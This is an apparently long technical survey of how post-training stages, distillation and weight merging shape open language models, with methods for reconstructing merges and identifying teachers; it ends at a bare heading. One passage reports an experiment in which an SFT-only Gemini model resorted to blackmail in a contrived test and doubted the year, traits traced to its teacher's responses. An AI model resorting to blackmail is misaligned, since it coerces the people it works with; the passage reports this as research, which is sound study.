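Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives more settings than the Qwen3 report, including the learning rate and β for DPO and the proportions of different subjects in the SFT data. But the recipe is harder to divide into stages. Meta carried out six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by DPO. For each round, it collected new preference data and had its latest models write new training responses. At each stage, it also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

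The phrase "the DPO stage" is therefore ambiguous for Llama 3. DPO in an early round could change how a model writes, and SFT in the next round could pass that change on by training on the model's responses. Meta describes SFT as starting from a pretrained checkpoint. If every round restarted there, the weight changes from early rounds did not carry over, and those rounds influenced the released model only through its training data.

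Gemma 3 27B has a circuit that lets it detect injected concepts. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists distillation from a larger chat model, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from human preference data, code execution and known answers to mathematics problems. It does not list DPO, the stage at which detection first became reliable in Olmo, so the Olmo result can't be matched to a stage of Gemma's recipe. Some form of preference training is still a plausible source of the circuit, since Google's reinforcement learning also favoured responses that people preferred. Distillation is plausible too, and the Olmo experiments did not test it.

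The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, names four stages: SFT, reinforcement learning across several subjects, training twelve specialist models, and distilling those specialists into one model. Upstage explains at length how it built training tasks for coding, office work and tool use, but says the composition of the data for SFT and the first round of reinforcement learning is outside the report's scope.

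This omission would matter to a researcher who found a refusal mechanism in Solar Open 2. One of the twelve specialists was for safety, so it is an obvious candidate for the source. But the undisclosed SFT data may also have included refusals, so the researcher could not rule out that earlier stage. The researcher could conclude from the report that rewards for correct outcomes played no part in the final distillation, because Upstage trained the model there only to match the specialists' probabilities.

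Recent announcements contain even less information. When Meta introduced Llama 4 in April 2025, it listed the stages in order as light SFT, online reinforcement learning and light DPO, but published neither the data nor the checkpoints. A copy of the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model card hosted by AxionML mentions very large-scale reinforcement learning for agents and lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training".

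Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026. *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) describes the architecture, the licence and a training emphasis on long office and coding tasks, but none of these details identifies a post-training stage. Alibaba has not released the weights of the larger Qwen4-Max, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). If Alibaba again uses its largest models as teachers, outsiders will be unable to examine either the recipe or the teacher's internals.

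### What a base model may already have learned

Even a complete post-training recipe starts from a base model, and developers increasingly pretrain that model on material once reserved for post-training. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3, including instructions, textbooks and answers to questions. Qwen3 could therefore have acquired a behavior of those older models before its post-training began. A later phase of pretraining added about 5 trillion tokens, about 14% of all the pretraining data, with more reasoning, science, code and synthetic text.

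Upstage added reasoning and agent data to Solar Open 2 during the last phase of pretraining, which also extended the length of text the model could handle. In the technical report, Upstage attributes an overall drop in performance during this phase to the change in data. To compensate, it merged four intermediate checkpoints into the final pretrained model. Post-training therefore began from a merged model that had already been trained on examples of agents at work.

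Some base models have already been trained on the chat format. According to Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the special tokens that mark the start and end of a turn were trained so that developers could fine-tune the model efficiently with the official chat template. This matters for model diffing because many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on such tokens. With a model like Qwen3.5, the base model could already have features for the chat format.

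A mechanism that the base and chat models share may look like a product of ordinary pretraining even if the model learned it from instruction data late in pretraining. Comparing the two models would also miss changes that came before the base release, such as the rise in how often Olmo says it is being tested.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

One of the clearest warnings about crediting RLVR with new abilities came from an experiment with rewards that carried no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH-500:

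| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned earlier. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it can't run, and its answers are more often correct when it does. It did this in 65% of responses before training and over 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. In their account, reinforcement learning made an existing habit more frequent, which helped only because the habit was useful.

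Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favour a habit because of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average, so without clipping, random rewards should push every response up as often as down. They argue that clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and so tends to reinforce what the model already prefers. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

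*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that the model's training data had included the test questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen reproduced none of the questions from a test released after the model. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these problems, but random and wrong rewards did not.

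The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't prove that contamination explains every gain from spurious rewards. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2025) argues that these rewards can also help models on uncontaminated problems. It also disputes the account of clipping. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, and that this alone isn't enough to improve performance.

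Whether the model had memorised the answers or learned a useful style of reasoning, its ability must have come from earlier training, because a random reward could not have taught it mathematics. A rising score during RLVR therefore shows that the model became better at producing correct answers on that test, but not that RLVR built the mechanism that finds them.

The rise from 70.1 to 85.1 in the Qwen3 report should be read with the same caution. Qwen3's rewards were meaningful and the training problems had automatic checks, so the experiment with random rewards does not show that the gain was spurious. But the AIME'24 problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen3, and outsiders can't search the model's training data for them. Outsiders could run the completion test on the smaller base models, but not on the base version of the flagship whose score rose.

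### Similar models that respond differently to the same stage

Late pretraining can also change the effect of a later stage without leaving any sign in the usual tests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, using a different source for each copy, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text included harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through identical SFT and DPO.

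After SFT, the copy trained on web pages and the one trained on safety text were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO then had different effects on how often they refused harmful requests:

| Set of harmful requests | Fall in refusals after web text (points) | Fall in refusals after safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
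| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Overall | 32.2 | 24.0 |

These figures are averages over three random seeds, and the overall gap of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9. The other four copies had little or no protection compared with the web copy. The protection also disappeared when the model saw the safety text earlier in pretraining instead of at the end. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced DPO with GRPO on a simple arithmetic task. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the one trained on safety text lost far less of its tendency to refuse.

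A researcher with the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the web copy would correctly conclude that a 32-point fall happened during the DPO stage. But the size of the fall was partly due to text the model was trained on before its base release. The researcher could not learn this from the full post-training recipe, including every preference pair, because the recipe was the same for both copies.

The experiment used small models, and the effect nearly disappeared when the additional text amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier pretraining. The late phase in Qwen3's pretraining was far larger than that, but its content was different. How strongly it influenced the later stages is unknown.

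### How much developers disclose

Most large developers disclose little about how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 the year before. The team had replaced some indicators and made others stricter, which may explain part of the fall. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

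Publishing weights does not guarantee openness about training. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, though all five companies have open flagship models. Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, and Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year. The low scores matter for interpretability because researchers rely heavily on these companies' models.

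Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba 6 of the 34 points for the resources and methods behind its model. Alibaba got credit for listing its stages, describing their objectives and naming the models that wrote synthetic data. It got none for outside access to the data, for describing the data well enough to replicate them, or for training code. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, information that would settle a dispute like the one over Qwen2.5-Math.

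Even a perfect score on those 34 indicators would not guarantee that outsiders could trace a mechanism to a stage, because none of the indicators covers stage checkpoints or settings such as each stage's learning rate.

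## What counts as a stage when specialists are distilled or merged?

Qwen3's flagship models went through their four post-training stages in sequence, so each stage changed the weights that the previous one had produced. In many recipes from 2026, the developer instead trains several specialists separately, then combines them into one model. Much of the post-training that shaped the released model may therefore have changed the weights of other networks.

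DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes such a recipe in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Starting from a base model, it trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist went through SFT on data from its domain, then reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained different specialists for different amounts of reasoning. Finally, it trained a single student by on-policy distillation from more than ten of these specialists. In the recipe for its previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the final step was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

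The recipe trains more than ten specialists from one base model, each in two stages, and then distills them all into one student. The student is public, but DeepSeek's report doesn't announce a release of the specialists or identify the checkpoint the student started from.

The weight changes from each training stage add up to the total difference between a base model and a chat model only if each stage started from the weights the previous stage produced. In DeepSeek-V4, SFT and reinforcement learning of the mathematics specialist changed the specialist's weights, so those changes are not part of the student's total.

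Three other developers combined specialists in different ways. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the one used by Reflection, an American company. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence merged its specialists' weights (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

| Model | Specialists | Post-training on the direct path to the released weights |
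|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | On-policy distillation, from an unspecified starting checkpoint |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten | SFT, RLVR, two rounds of on-policy distillation |
| Beam | Two | SFT, on-policy distillation |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Five | Merge of the specialists, SFT |

### What on-policy distillation trains the student to match

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher then reads it. At each position, let p(v) be the student's probability for the next token v and q(v) the teacher's. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence

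KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With several teachers, DeepSeek minimizes a weighted sum of these divergences. It intends the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

The divergence is "reverse" because the student's probabilities weight the sum, so it is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher would avoid. Suppose there are only two tokens. If the student gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. If the student gives it 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.64.

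A version of the method that needs less computation uses only the token y that the student generated, with log q(y) − log p(y) as the reward for that token. DeepSeek rejected this version because it makes the gradients noisy and often destabilizes training. NVIDIA found that it did consistently better on some agent benchmarks than matching the teacher's wider distribution. Two recipes that both list on-policy distillation can therefore use different losses.

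In either version, the loss depends on the teacher only through its output probabilities. DeepSeek sends the teachers' last-layer activations to the machines that train the student, but only to save memory. Each teacher's own output layer converts those activations into logits, and the loss never compares the teachers' activations with the student's.

A student can match its teacher's probabilities without copying the teacher's internals. If the teacher computes its logits as Wh, where h is its last-layer activations and W its output layer, then a student with activations Rh and output layer WR⁻¹ produces identical logits for any invertible matrix R. Earlier layers can differ in many more ways. A student that started from the same base model as its teacher may well share a mechanism with it, but a researcher would have to intervene on both models to show this.

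### Do distilled students resemble models trained by reinforcement learning?

In on-policy distillation, the model trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but has a target for every token, as in SFT. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* that its weight changes also fall between those of reinforcement learning and SFT. They started from one SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-8B and trained it on mathematics problems, either by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or by RLVR. They then compared the weight changes from each method with those SFT had made to the base model.

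| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged at bf16 precision | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the main directions in a typical layer | Over 10° | About 1° | Under 0.5° |
| Relative change in the strengths of each matrix's patterns | About 10⁻³ | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁵ |

The comparison between distillation and RLVR is fairly well matched, since both used the same starting point, prompts and learning rate, though RLVR ran for about three times as many steps. The SFT figures are harder to interpret because SFT used different data, a peak learning rate ten times higher, and more than 5,000 steps, compared with about 300 for distillation. When Shen and colleagues varied the teacher, student size and subject, distillation left between 48.6% and 57.1% of the weights unchanged. All the models belonged to the Qwen3 family.

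Distillation's updates also settled early into a few directions. About a fifth of the way through training, the team found the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's change so far and restricted all later updates to them. Distillation worked as well as it did without the restriction, while SFT did worse.

The size of the weight change is a less reliable clue to whether a stage used distillation or reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that distillation moved the weights substantially further than RLVR did. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that distillation moved them only 55% as far as reinforcement learning did. The choice of teacher may explain the disagreement. Shen and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher, whereas in the second study each teacher was a copy of the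 student's starting model that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether students keep their teachers' abilities outside the training data. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, each on a different set of mathematics problems, and distilled each one into a fresh copy of the starting model. On two easier mathematics tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' average score. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 percentage points below the starting model, a smaller drop than the teachers' 11.4 points.

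A better teacher did not fully solve the problem. Qwen3-32B was generally stronger than the student on the hard problems, but students it taught on the same narrow data still ended 3.0 points below the starting model. With a training set of 90% school mathematics problems and 10% problems from a broader collection, the student beat the starting model on all five tests. The prompts used for distillation therefore affect which of the teacher's abilities the student acquires or keeps, so a teacher may have had a mechanism that its student lacks.

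A student trained by two teachers can also fail to combine their skills. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to use long documents from another, and it improved on tests of each skill. On a test that required both, it scored 44, the same as the starting model, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. These results come mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model. A more limited experiment with the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B did not show that the weakness outside the training data became minor.

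### Nemotron 3 Ultra and the SFT inside its distillation stage

NVIDIA trained the student with SFT and RLVR on a broad mixture of tasks before distillation. The software engineering teacher started from the base model and went through its own SFT and reinforcement learning, while the instruction-following teacher continued from the student's RLVR checkpoint. That checkpoint also served as a teacher for areas without a specialist.

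After the first round of distillation, NVIDIA trained new teachers from the distilled student and used them in a second round, together with teachers from the first. A coding habit could therefore pass from a first-round teacher to the student, then to a new teacher trained for something else, and from there back to the student.

The distillation stage also contained some SFT. NVIDIA found that distillation worked poorly when the teacher and student had learned from very different SFT data, because the student's text was then unfamiliar to the teacher. It therefore gave the student a short warm-up on the teachers' data first. The effect was large for two kinds of agent task:

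| Test | Before distillation | After distillation without warm-up | After warm-up and distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The SFT warm-up and on-policy distillation together gained 17.8 points on GDPval, while distillation without the warm-up gained only 6.4. The comparison has no score for the warm-up alone, so the remaining 11.4 points could come from SFT directly or from SFT making the distillation more effective. A researcher with only the checkpoints from before and after the whole process might credit the full gain to distillation.

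The warm-up hardly helped with the expert questions. NVIDIA says this is because the teacher's advantage there came from extra training, including SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student rarely produced similar reasoning. On-policy distillation can correct only what the student writes, so it helps little when the student never attempts the right approach.

NVIDIA published the base model, the final model and a reward model it used for training on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists no checkpoints for the specialist teachers, or for the student after RLVR or after the first round of distillation.

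### Beam and reinforcement learning at one remove

Reflection trained two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for conversation, safety and helpfulness. The project generated over 100 million attempts at tasks, and Reflection believes its reinforcement learning was among the largest runs by any open laboratory. The student model, however, started from the checkpoint at the end of mid-training rather than from either expert. Reflection trained it with SFT on both experts' SFT data and on responses the experts had written, then distilled it from the experts' probabilities without any external reward.

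Reinforcement learning therefore influenced Beam only through the experts' text and probabilities, just as it influenced the small Qwen3 models through their larger teachers. SFT alone, which included training on the experts' text, did not recover both experts' performance, so either consolidation step could have passed on a given mechanism.

For each response, Reflection chose the teacher at random, with odds that depended on the task. The agentic expert supervised all the mathematics and coding, and the alignment expert supervised all the conversation and safety tasks. Instruction following and long documents had an even split. Suppose the agentic expert, with probabilities q_A, supervises a fraction r of the responses, and the alignment expert, with probabilities q_B, supervises the rest. For a fixed preceding text, the expected loss is

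Σ p(v) [log p(v) − r log q_A(v) − (1 − r) log q_B(v)]

and it is lowest when

p(v) ∝ q_A(v)^r · q_B(v)^(1−r)

If two experts give the first of two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the experts are weighted equally, the ideal student gives that token 0.75. This matches neither expert, so the behaviour can't be cleanly attributed to either one.

Reflection worried about a related problem it calls split-braining, in which the student acts like one teacher on some prompts and like the other elsewhere. To test for it, the team placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. Performance did not drop significantly, but models sometimes ignored small prompt changes, such as a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues to behave like the alignment expert. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, some features tied to the agentic expert's prompts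 seem deeply ingrained. A researcher who studies a merged student with only one kind of prompt may therefore see mostly one teacher's influence.

### Merging scales a parent's stages together

Model merging skips the text and combines weights directly. In the simplest form, every parent starts from the same weights θ₀, parent i ends at θᵢ, and the developer chooses a coefficient cᵢ for each:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ cᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

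If SFT changed parent A's weights by s_A and reinforcement learning then changed them by r_A, parent A's contribution is c_A(s_A + r_A), so the same coefficient scales both stages.

In a toy example, two parents start from the same model, which has two weights, both 0. Parent A's SFT adds 3 to the first weight and its reinforcement learning adds 1, which gives (4, 0). Parent B's SFT and reinforcement learning each add 1 to the second weight, which gives (0, 2). Merging the parents with coefficients of 0.5 each gives (2, 1). The first weight of the merged model contains 1.5 from A's SFT and 0.5 from A's reinforcement learning. If A's SFT had added 6 and its reinforcement learning had subtracted 2, the merged model would be the same. Even someone who had both parents' weights and knew both coefficients could not tell these histories apart.

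Merging can also produce a behaviour that none of the parents had. If the behaviour's strength is the product of the two weights, it is 0 in both parents and 2 in the merged model. No stage of either parent's training produced the behaviour, although it depends on changes from both.

The starting weights θ₀ don't have to be a base model. For the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, the K2 Team alternated two stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics with two on coding. It then trained separate experts for instruction following and science from the last checkpoint and merged them with the simple formula. The four shared stages are part of θ₀, so the merge includes their changes at full strength, and the coefficients scale only what each expert learned afterwards.

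### K2-Horizon's five merged experts

The K2 Team built the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon by merging five experts, each trained with reinforcement learning directly from the last mid-training checkpoint. The experts covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following, which included admitting ignorance. None had a separate SFT stage, so all of each expert's change from that checkpoint came from reinforcement learning.

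For most weights, the team averaged only over the experts that had changed that weight by more than 0.00001. If one expert changed a weight by 0.0003 and the other four did not change it, the merge kept the full 0.0003 instead of a fifth of it. If two experts changed it by 0.0002 and 0.0004, the merge changed it by 0.0003. An expert therefore had no single coefficient, because its share varied from one weight to the next and depended on what the others had learned.

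For attention matrices and others that process every token, the team combined the experts' rotations of each matrix's patterns but kept the patterns' original strengths. This loses little in K2-Horizon, where rebuilding an expert's matrix with the original strengths missed a median of 1.4% of the expert's change.

The merge took a few minutes and kept most of the experts' gains. The middle column gives the score of the expert for that skill:

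| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.8 | – | 46.1 |

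On Omniscience, the merged model gained 19.8 points over the starting checkpoint, while the expert for that skill gained only 5.7. The K2 Team takes such results as a sign that merging lets skills transfer between domains. These results don't prove that the merge created anything new, because the comparison includes only one expert's score per test. Another expert may already have avoided false answers as well as the merged model did. Similarly, one of the experts may already have matched the merged model on command-line tasks, which had no expert of their own.

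The team then applied SFT to the merged model on 330 billion tokens to close remaining gaps. Reinforcement learning therefore came before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. The two medium-sized models in the family, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, had no reinforcement learning and went straight from mid-training to SFT, so a finding about how reinforcement learning shaped the flagship doesn't apply to them.

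### Traits that come from another model's training

The K2 Team generated K2-Horizon's SFT data mainly with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. A habit in K2-Horizon could therefore come from the training of a DeepSeek specialist, two models earlier and at another company. A 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows that this kind of inheritance happens.

The team studied a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning. It often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. It also expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. Olmo 3 did not show these traits after its SFT.

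To find the source, the researchers trained the Gemini base model several times on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, changing only which model wrote the responses (the teacher). With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student still doubted the date and blackmailed. With Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both traits largely disappeared. Tests with responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also showed that the teacher mattered. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

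The researchers next tested small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's responses to these prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest. Training it on Olmo's responses to these prompts and Gemini's to the rest removed the doubt. Yet dropping the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's responses to the rest left the doubt almost unchanged. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts.

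The remaining Gemini responses could evidently produce the trait when nothing contradicted them. A researcher who only deleted the suspicious examples would have wrongly concluded that those examples played no part. Removing a whole stage can mislead in the same way, because when several sources can each produce a trait, removing one of them may change nothing.

How the traits spread is less clear. Some students pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data when both models started from the same weights, which is called subliminal learning. Google DeepMind considers this an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often. The blackmail result needs some caution, since Olmo may have avoided blackmail because it rarely noticed the opportunity.

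The experiment traces two traits to the teacher's responses, but not to a stage of the teacher's training. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have acquired them in pretraining, reinforcement learning or SFT on text from an older model. Finding out would require the teacher's checkpoints from each stage, which outsiders don't have.

### Which branch, which teacher, which consolidation step?

For a model like DeepSeek-V4, asking which stage produced a mechanism is too vague. A researcher needs to ask which branch first contained it, which teacher passed it on, and whether the consolidation step copied it, changed it or created it. The stage-by-stage comparison still works within a branch. To connect a branch to the released model, the researcher can compare the consolidated model θ with θ₋ᵢ, the model that the same consolidation would have produced without specialist i:

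τᵢ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ᵢ)

where γ again measures a behaviour on input x. The cost of finding θ₋ᵢ depends on the method. A merge can be repeated in minutes by anyone who has the parents' weights. The K2 Team released its merging code and checkpoints from every training stage, 68 of them for the flagship, which makes *K2-Horizon* the best public case for such a test. But the test would apply to the merged model and not to the finished one, unless the researcher also repeated the SFT on 330 billion tokens.

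With on-policy distillation, finding θ₋ᵢ means training the student again, because the changes from separate teachers can't simply be subtracted. When Wang and colleagues distilled several teachers into one student, the best weighted sum of the weight changes in the corresponding single-teacher students explained only 11% to 19% of the squared size of the multi-teacher student's weight change. The Gemini experiment is a reason to try replacing a teacher as well as removing it, because the other teachers may supply the same trait.

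If the test points to one specialist, the researcher must then ask where that specialist got the mechanism. Nemotron's reasoning teacher, for example, may have got it from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solutions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was itself distilled from more than ten specialists.

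## Can hidden steps be reconstructed from released weights and outputs?

The base and chat weights alone don't show what each stage did, but researchers can still infer individual facts about the recipe from a released model. With extra information, they have worked out the proportions of a merge, the teacher that generated a student's SFT responses, the rough mixture of a training set, and the order in which a model learned groups of facts. Getting that information is usually the obstacle, because these methods need a list of candidate parents or teachers, an earlier checkpoint, or samples of the training data, and a developer who keeps the recipe undisclosed may release none of them.

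### The proportions of a merge

Merging is the easiest step to reconstruct because it is plain arithmetic. In the earlier example, with parents at (4, 0) and (0, 2) and a merged model at (2, 1), the weights alone show that each parent had a coefficient of 0.5. A real merge has only a few unknown coefficients and billions of weights to check them against.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that does this without downloading whole models. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix, at positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size. Samples from two models of the same shape therefore line up weight by weight. If y is the sample from the merged model and xᵢ the sample from parent i, then for most merging methods

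y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ

Ordinary regression gives unreliable values for the coefficients αᵢ, because parents that started from the same base still have almost identical weights. The tool therefore requires the coefficients to add up to 1. With the shared base x₀ among the candidates, the equation becomes

y − x₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

where the sum now covers only the other candidates. Each term is the change that training made to one parent. Separate training runs usually change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so their contributions are easy to tell apart.

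To decide whether a model is a merge at all, the tool calculates a gain, the share of the best single parent's error that disappears when the other parents are added. An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning has a gain of about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tuned model that is not a merge can still reach about 0.25 by chance, so the tool calls a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on three models with known histories:

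| Model | Known history | Recovered proportions | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Two parents, proportions vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 0.78 | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Three parents: 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347, 0.291 | 0.219 | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descends from Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B | About 0 | Single parent |

NeuralPipe's published recipe mixes its parent models in proportions that change from layer to layer, with opposite curves for the attention and MLP matrices. Fitting each layer separately reproduced both curves, with correlations of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for MLP. The only visible error in the MLP curve was at the first layer, where the parents were so similar that almost any proportions would fit.

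The proportions for Monarch were also close to the published ones, but the gain was too low to certify a merge. Monarch's merging method randomly drops some of each parent's changes, which adds noise about as large as the changes themselves. Two of its parents had also changed in nearly the same direction. Lowering the threshold would have certified Monarch but also labelled some ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

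An incomplete list of candidates can give misleading proportions. When the list for AlphaMonarch included the model's grandparents but not Monarch, the tool assigned one grandparent a proportion of 0.44. It did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but anyone who looked only at the proportions could have mistaken them for a recipe.

For most closed recipes, any list of parent models an outsider could make would omit the true ones. For example, Meta averaged several models at each stage of Llama 3's post-training but did not publish them. K2-Horizon's five experts are public, but they were merged with a rule that did not use a single coefficient for each expert, and the merge was followed by SFT on 330 billion tokens, which could easily push the gain below the threshold. Even a correct coefficient would combine the effects of all of a parent's training stages.

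The same samples can be used to identify the model that a chat model started from. On 13 public models with documented origins, the tool identified the right parent every time and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. This check is useful before subtracting weights, because using the wrong base model would add differences that post-training did not cause.

### The teacher behind a distilled model

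Comparing weights cannot reveal a teacher, because a student learns from its teacher's text or probabilities and need not share any weights with it. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose an early method for detecting distillation that compares the student's outputs with each candidate teacher's, but they tested it only on image models.

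For language models, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how a student has shifted from an earlier model of the same family. Each candidate teacher answers a set of prompts. For a response y of n tokens, the score is

[log π_S(y) − log π_R(y)] / n

where π_S is the probability under the student and π_R the probability under the earlier model, called the reference. The candidate whose responses have the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

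The reference matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a student's average log-probability per token is −0.5 for teacher A's text and −0.8 for teacher B's, while the reference's averages are −0.55 and −1.2. Training raised the average by 0.4 for B's text and only 0.05 for A's, which points to B even though the student gives A's text the higher log-probability.

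Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students, each on responses from one of three teachers. Given four candidates, their method identified the right teacher for all 19, while the student's probabilities alone did so for only two. The signal appeared after just 32 training examples. Given ten candidates, the method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven public models.

These results depended on access to the teacher's reasoning. The method never identified R1 from its final answers alone. This seriously limits its use on closed reasoning models that hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

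Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is also harder than picking the best match from a list that includes the teacher. The researchers set a threshold for how far the top candidate had to lead the second. The threshold was 85.5% accurate on the students they had trained, but only 53.6% accurate on the public models. When they held out one teacher at a time and set the threshold using the others, accuracy was 60.5%. An auditor who suspects an unfamiliar teacher therefore can't rely on a threshold from earlier cases.

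Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models with undisclosed teachers:

- **QwQ-32B.** With QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the best match. The dates fit, since R1 came out between the two Qwen releases.
- **DeepSeek-R1.** OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, but the reference was a much older DeepSeek model.
- **GPT-OSS.** DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. OpenAI has released no suitable earlier model of the same family, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL and considered the result highly uncertain.

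They describe all three results as preliminary. The candidates may have been trained on one another's outputs, so a high rank could reflect a shared ancestor. The method also assumes a single teacher and SFT as the last stage, while recent recipes often use many teachers and several stages. If the QwQ result held up, it would matter for other models, because QwQ-32B generated the responses for the first SFT stage of the Qwen3 flagships. A behavior in Qwen3 could then have come from DeepSeek-R1 through QwQ-32B.

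### Finding the teacher after further training

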